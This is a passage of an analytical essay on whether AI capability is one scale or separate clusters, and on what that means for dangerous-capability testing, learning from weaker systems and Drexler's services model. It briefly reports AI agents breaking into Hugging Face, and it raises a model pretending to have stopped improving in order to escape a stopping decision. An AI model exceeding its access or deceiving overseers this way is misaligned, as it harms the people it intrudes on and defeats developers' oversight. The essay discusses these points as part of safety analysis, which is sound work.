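The last column matters if the company considers a biology score of 80 dangerous. The mixed assumption gives the highest risk of the three. The single scale puts the forecast close to 80 with little uncertainty, while separate clusters give a lower forecast with much more uncertainty. The mixed assumption raises that lower forecast and keeps most of the uncertainty. The ranking depends on the danger threshold. If it were 70, the chances would be 93 per cent under the single scale, 55 per cent under the mixed assumption and 31 per cent under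 separate clusters.

The correlation also has to hold for the next model. If scores rose together only because the company paid for work on every subject, as in Burnham's contingent world, cancelling the biology work would stop biology scores from rising with the rest.

These forecasts differ only in how many dimensions they assume, but sudden growth in a skill would also change them. Suppose the biology score depends heavily on one skill, which the new model has a 20 per cent chance of having learned. The model will score about 90 with the skill and about 55 without it. The average forecast is then 62, a score the model is very unlikely to get, and the chance of passing 80 is 20 per cent. The company would do better to test for the skill than to extrapolate the average. A threshold of general intelligence would matter only if the new model had crossed it, and earlier scores in every subject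 could then be a poor guide.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

If a single scale described AI models well, one good measurement could warn of many dangers. A developer could find the level at which models can hack well-protected systems or help make a biological weapon, and then monitor each new model's score on that scale. If abilities form separate clusters, each dangerous ability needs its own test, because a model with a low average score can still be very good at one of them. For example, a model that scores 95 at hacking and 20 on nine other abilities averages 27.5. A rule that required safety tests only for models averaging above 35 would exempt this model but cover one that scored a harmless 40 on everything.

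The two views also imply different chances that a model will have any or all of a set of dangerous abilities. Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a dangerous level in any one of ten abilities. If the abilities are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that it reaches a dangerous level in at least one and almost no chance that it does so in all ten. If a single scale determines all ten abilities, and each becomes dangerous at the same point on it, there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous in all ten and a 95 per cent chance that it is dangerous in none. A model is therefore more likely to be dangerous in some way if abilities form clusters, but more likely to have all the abilities a complicated attack needs if they lie on a single scale.

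Developers test for each danger separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and at the lower level of High in biology and chemistry. The model does not reach High in AI self-improvement.

These ratings are weak evidence for clusters because each domain defines its levels differently. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In biology, a model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without people. If the biology standard is harder to meet, a model would reach Critical in cybersecurity first even if capability were a single scale.

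The four tests OpenAI uses for the High level in biology are more informative because the company compares each score with a mark based on human experts. Astra refuses to answer some dangerous questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct.

| Test | Astra | Counting refusals as correct | Expert mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
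| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge of biological threats | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra scores far above the expert baseline in virology. It scores below the baseline on published protocols, even if refusals count as correct, but above it on unpublished protocols, which seems a very similar task. The baselines for these three tests are rough because each came from only 12 to 36 experts, but a single biology score would hide the differences. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four adjusted scores are above the baseline.

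Separate tests also have a weakness because somebody has to think of each danger in advance. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is a step in designing gene therapies, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Although Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, they outperformed sophisticated models built specifically for protein work. If abilities formed strictly separate clusters, such surprises should be rare.

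If capability is partly general and partly clustered, a large rise in a general index is a reason to repeat every safety test, including those in fields the developer has not worked on. The separate results then help the developer decide which uses to restrict. Separate tests would be redundant if all capability lay on a single scale, and the index could not be used to predict any particular danger if skills formed entirely separate clusters. A limit on one number, such as the proposed cap on log-perplexity, would restrain only the dangers that rise with that number.

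Anthropic uses different safeguards for different subjects on the same underlying model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI systems detected requests about cybersecurity, or about biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of these safeguards removed. A small group of cyberdefenders got a version without the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones.

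Developers need more tests if capability has more dimensions, and they should run them more often if it grows quickly. If an ability can appear suddenly between two versions of a model, testing only the finished version may reveal it too late, whether the ability belongs to a cluster or improves along with all the others.

### What a strange mistake proves

Poor results are also hard to interpret. Researchers can make an image-labelling program give a picture an absurd label by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel question the common criticism that such mistakes show the program never understood what it was labelling. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. They also cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that such programs respond consistently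 to features of the images that people can't see.

Even if intelligence had only one dimension, a single egregious mistake would not be enough to show that a system was nowhere near human level, because a test can still be unreliable. On Epoch AI's index, for example, a model whose capability is 20 points above the difficulty of WeirdML should score only about 83 per cent on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore overstate what a single scale implies when they say that one such mistake would be enough.

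A mistake is weaker evidence that a system lacks broad ability if broadly able systems often make it too. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has broad ability, and systems without broad ability fail an easy question 30 per cent of the time. If broadly able systems fail it only 1 per cent of the time, one failure lowers the chance to 3 per cent. If they fail it 15 per cent of the time, because their blind spots are unlike people's, one failure lowers the chance only to 33 per cent.

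The same caution applies to excellent results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that performance on IQ puzzles correlates with other abilities within one species, humans, so the correlation may not hold for AI models.

A ridiculous error is therefore a poor reason to believe that a model is harmless, though it can still justify not using the model for a particular job. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays needs to know which X-rays the software misreads, whatever else it can do.

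Strange mistakes do little to show that AI has not crossed a threshold of general intelligence, which is a separate claim people also use them to support. Even if Ruthenis is right that universality is all-or-nothing, a universal system can still be wrong, just as a computer that can run any program can run one with errors in it.

### Learning from weaker systems

Jan Kulveit thinks that beliefs about continuity lie behind many disagreements over AI safety. *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) contrasts a true step on a graph with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. The difference matters because a slope includes systems with intermediate capabilities. Some might reason generally but only within limits, and others might try to deceive people but do it badly.

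Such systems would give developers more than one attempt at making AI safe. Developers could test safety methods on them and see which ones failed. They could also make a system of roughly human ability safe, then use it to help keep its successors safe.

Kulveit gives the example of a company that constantly tests a large model for deception during training. If the ability grows continuously, the model will not go from very bad at deception to catastrophically good at it in one training step. The company can see the scores rising and slow or stop training.

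One reader replied that continuous growth can still be too fast to help. If somebody invented an algorithm that took a system from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours, nobody would have time to learn from the stages in between. Kulveit answered that developers choose whether to continue training, so with sensible oversight they could stop at around human level. Another reader objected that the system might pretend to have stopped improving.

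Simple arithmetic shows when the slope is gentle enough:

number of useful tests = width of the useful range / (growth per month × months between tests)

Suppose the systems worth learning from score between 40 and 60. If scores rise by 2 points a month, monthly tests will catch about ten such systems. If scores rise by 40 points a month, monthly tests have only a 50 per cent chance of catching even one. Whether growth is continuous therefore matters less than how much scores rise between tests. Kulveit also notes that progress can look abrupt when plotted against time but more gradual when plotted against the amount of learning. Developers could therefore schedule tests by the amount of training rather than by date.

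Another objection applies even if growth is smooth and slow. At some point, a system becomes able to cause a catastrophe, and because developers can't let it do so during training, it would first have that option in real use. The slightly weaker system before it may have behaved well only because it never had the option. Similarly, a bank that has seen a clerk be honest with petty cash knows little about what the clerk would do with the keys to the vault.

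This objection requires only a point at which some particular action becomes possible, which smooth growth can reach without a threshold in general intelligence. Ruthenis's view would make the problem worse, because weaker systems would lack the capacity that makes general intelligence dangerous, so developers could not study it in advance. Kulveit observes that people who assume a jump in one variable often assume jumps in others, although this does not logically follow.

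If intelligence is strictly a single scale, a system might become dangerous in many ways at about the same time. If abilities are partly separate, the first dangerous systems will probably be dangerous in only a few ways, and developers could learn from a model that is good at hacking but poor at biology. The lessons that carry over best would be about problems common to both dangers, such as how to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. Methods for detecting malicious code would be much less useful for biology.

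Events in 2026 give Kulveit's account some support. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in a new model, and in September it rated Astra as Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol was thus an intermediate step, and testing cybersecurity separately gave OpenAI a warning before release. OpenAI also tightened its controls on training and testing after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. But it published its safety reports on GPT-5.6 and Astra only about ten weeks apart, which left little time to learn from the first model before the second.

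Kulveit argues that continuous progress could still be dangerous. Even if developers made every human-level system almost perfectly safe, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood. Gradual progress would also change politics and daily life a great deal before the most capable systems arrived, so early lessons about AI might carry over better than early lessons about how governments will respond to it.

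### Specialised services or one general system

Whether abilities are separate also affects what kind of AI companies build. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that general intelligence could consist of many services, such as translation, engineering design and medical advice, with other services to coordinate them. It need not be a single agent with its own goals.

Drexler compares the services to tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with larger tiles for more versatile services. When no tile covers a task, a service that develops new services builds one, so the task takes longer the first time. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French.

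Leading models in 2026 are much more general than this suggests. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* reports that one model leads on tests of advanced mathematics, abstract puzzles, computer work, science and health. The three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) differ in capability, speed and cost, and OpenAI does not assign them to different subjects. Mythos 5, a general model, also beat specialised models in their own field in work on virus shells.

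Costs help explain why. Suppose each single-task model costs $10 million to train, while a general model costs $2 billion to train and another $1 million to adapt to each task.

| Number of tasks | Separate models | One general model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $3 billion |

The general model becomes cheaper than specialised models at about 220 tasks. This holds only if most of what the model learns is useful for many tasks, as the single-scale view predicts. If the abilities had nothing in common, adapting the general model to a task would cost as much as training a new one. But running a large model costs more than running a small one, so a company that repeats one simple task millions of times may still prefer a specialised model.

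Drexler's picture fits the way people use these models better than the models themselves. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that systems with several components have become dominant. Anthropic describes a typical case in which Mythos 5 designed proteins by choosing and running specialised tools, and recovered when a step failed. In another project, Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a small model to recognise cells with the same role in different animals. The small model outperformed a model 100 times larger from a recent paper in *Science*. This is close to Drexler's service that develops new services, except that a general model provides it.

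Drexler argues that systems with bounded tasks avoid many of the dangers of an agent that pursues open-ended goals. A translation service, for example, might know a great deal about history, psychology and engineering, but it needs this knowledge only to turn one text into another, and has no need for long-term plans. The argument depends on the goal a system is given. Resolving the disputes about dimensions, jumps or thresholds would not settle that, because a company can give a general model a bounded task or a narrow trading program an open-ended goal.

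Drexler also wants different AI systems to propose plans, criticise them and monitor the work, so that safety does not depend on trusting any one component. This works best if the systems fail in different ways. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the faults in a plan, only 1 per cent will get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one general model and miss the same faults, 10 per cent will still get through.
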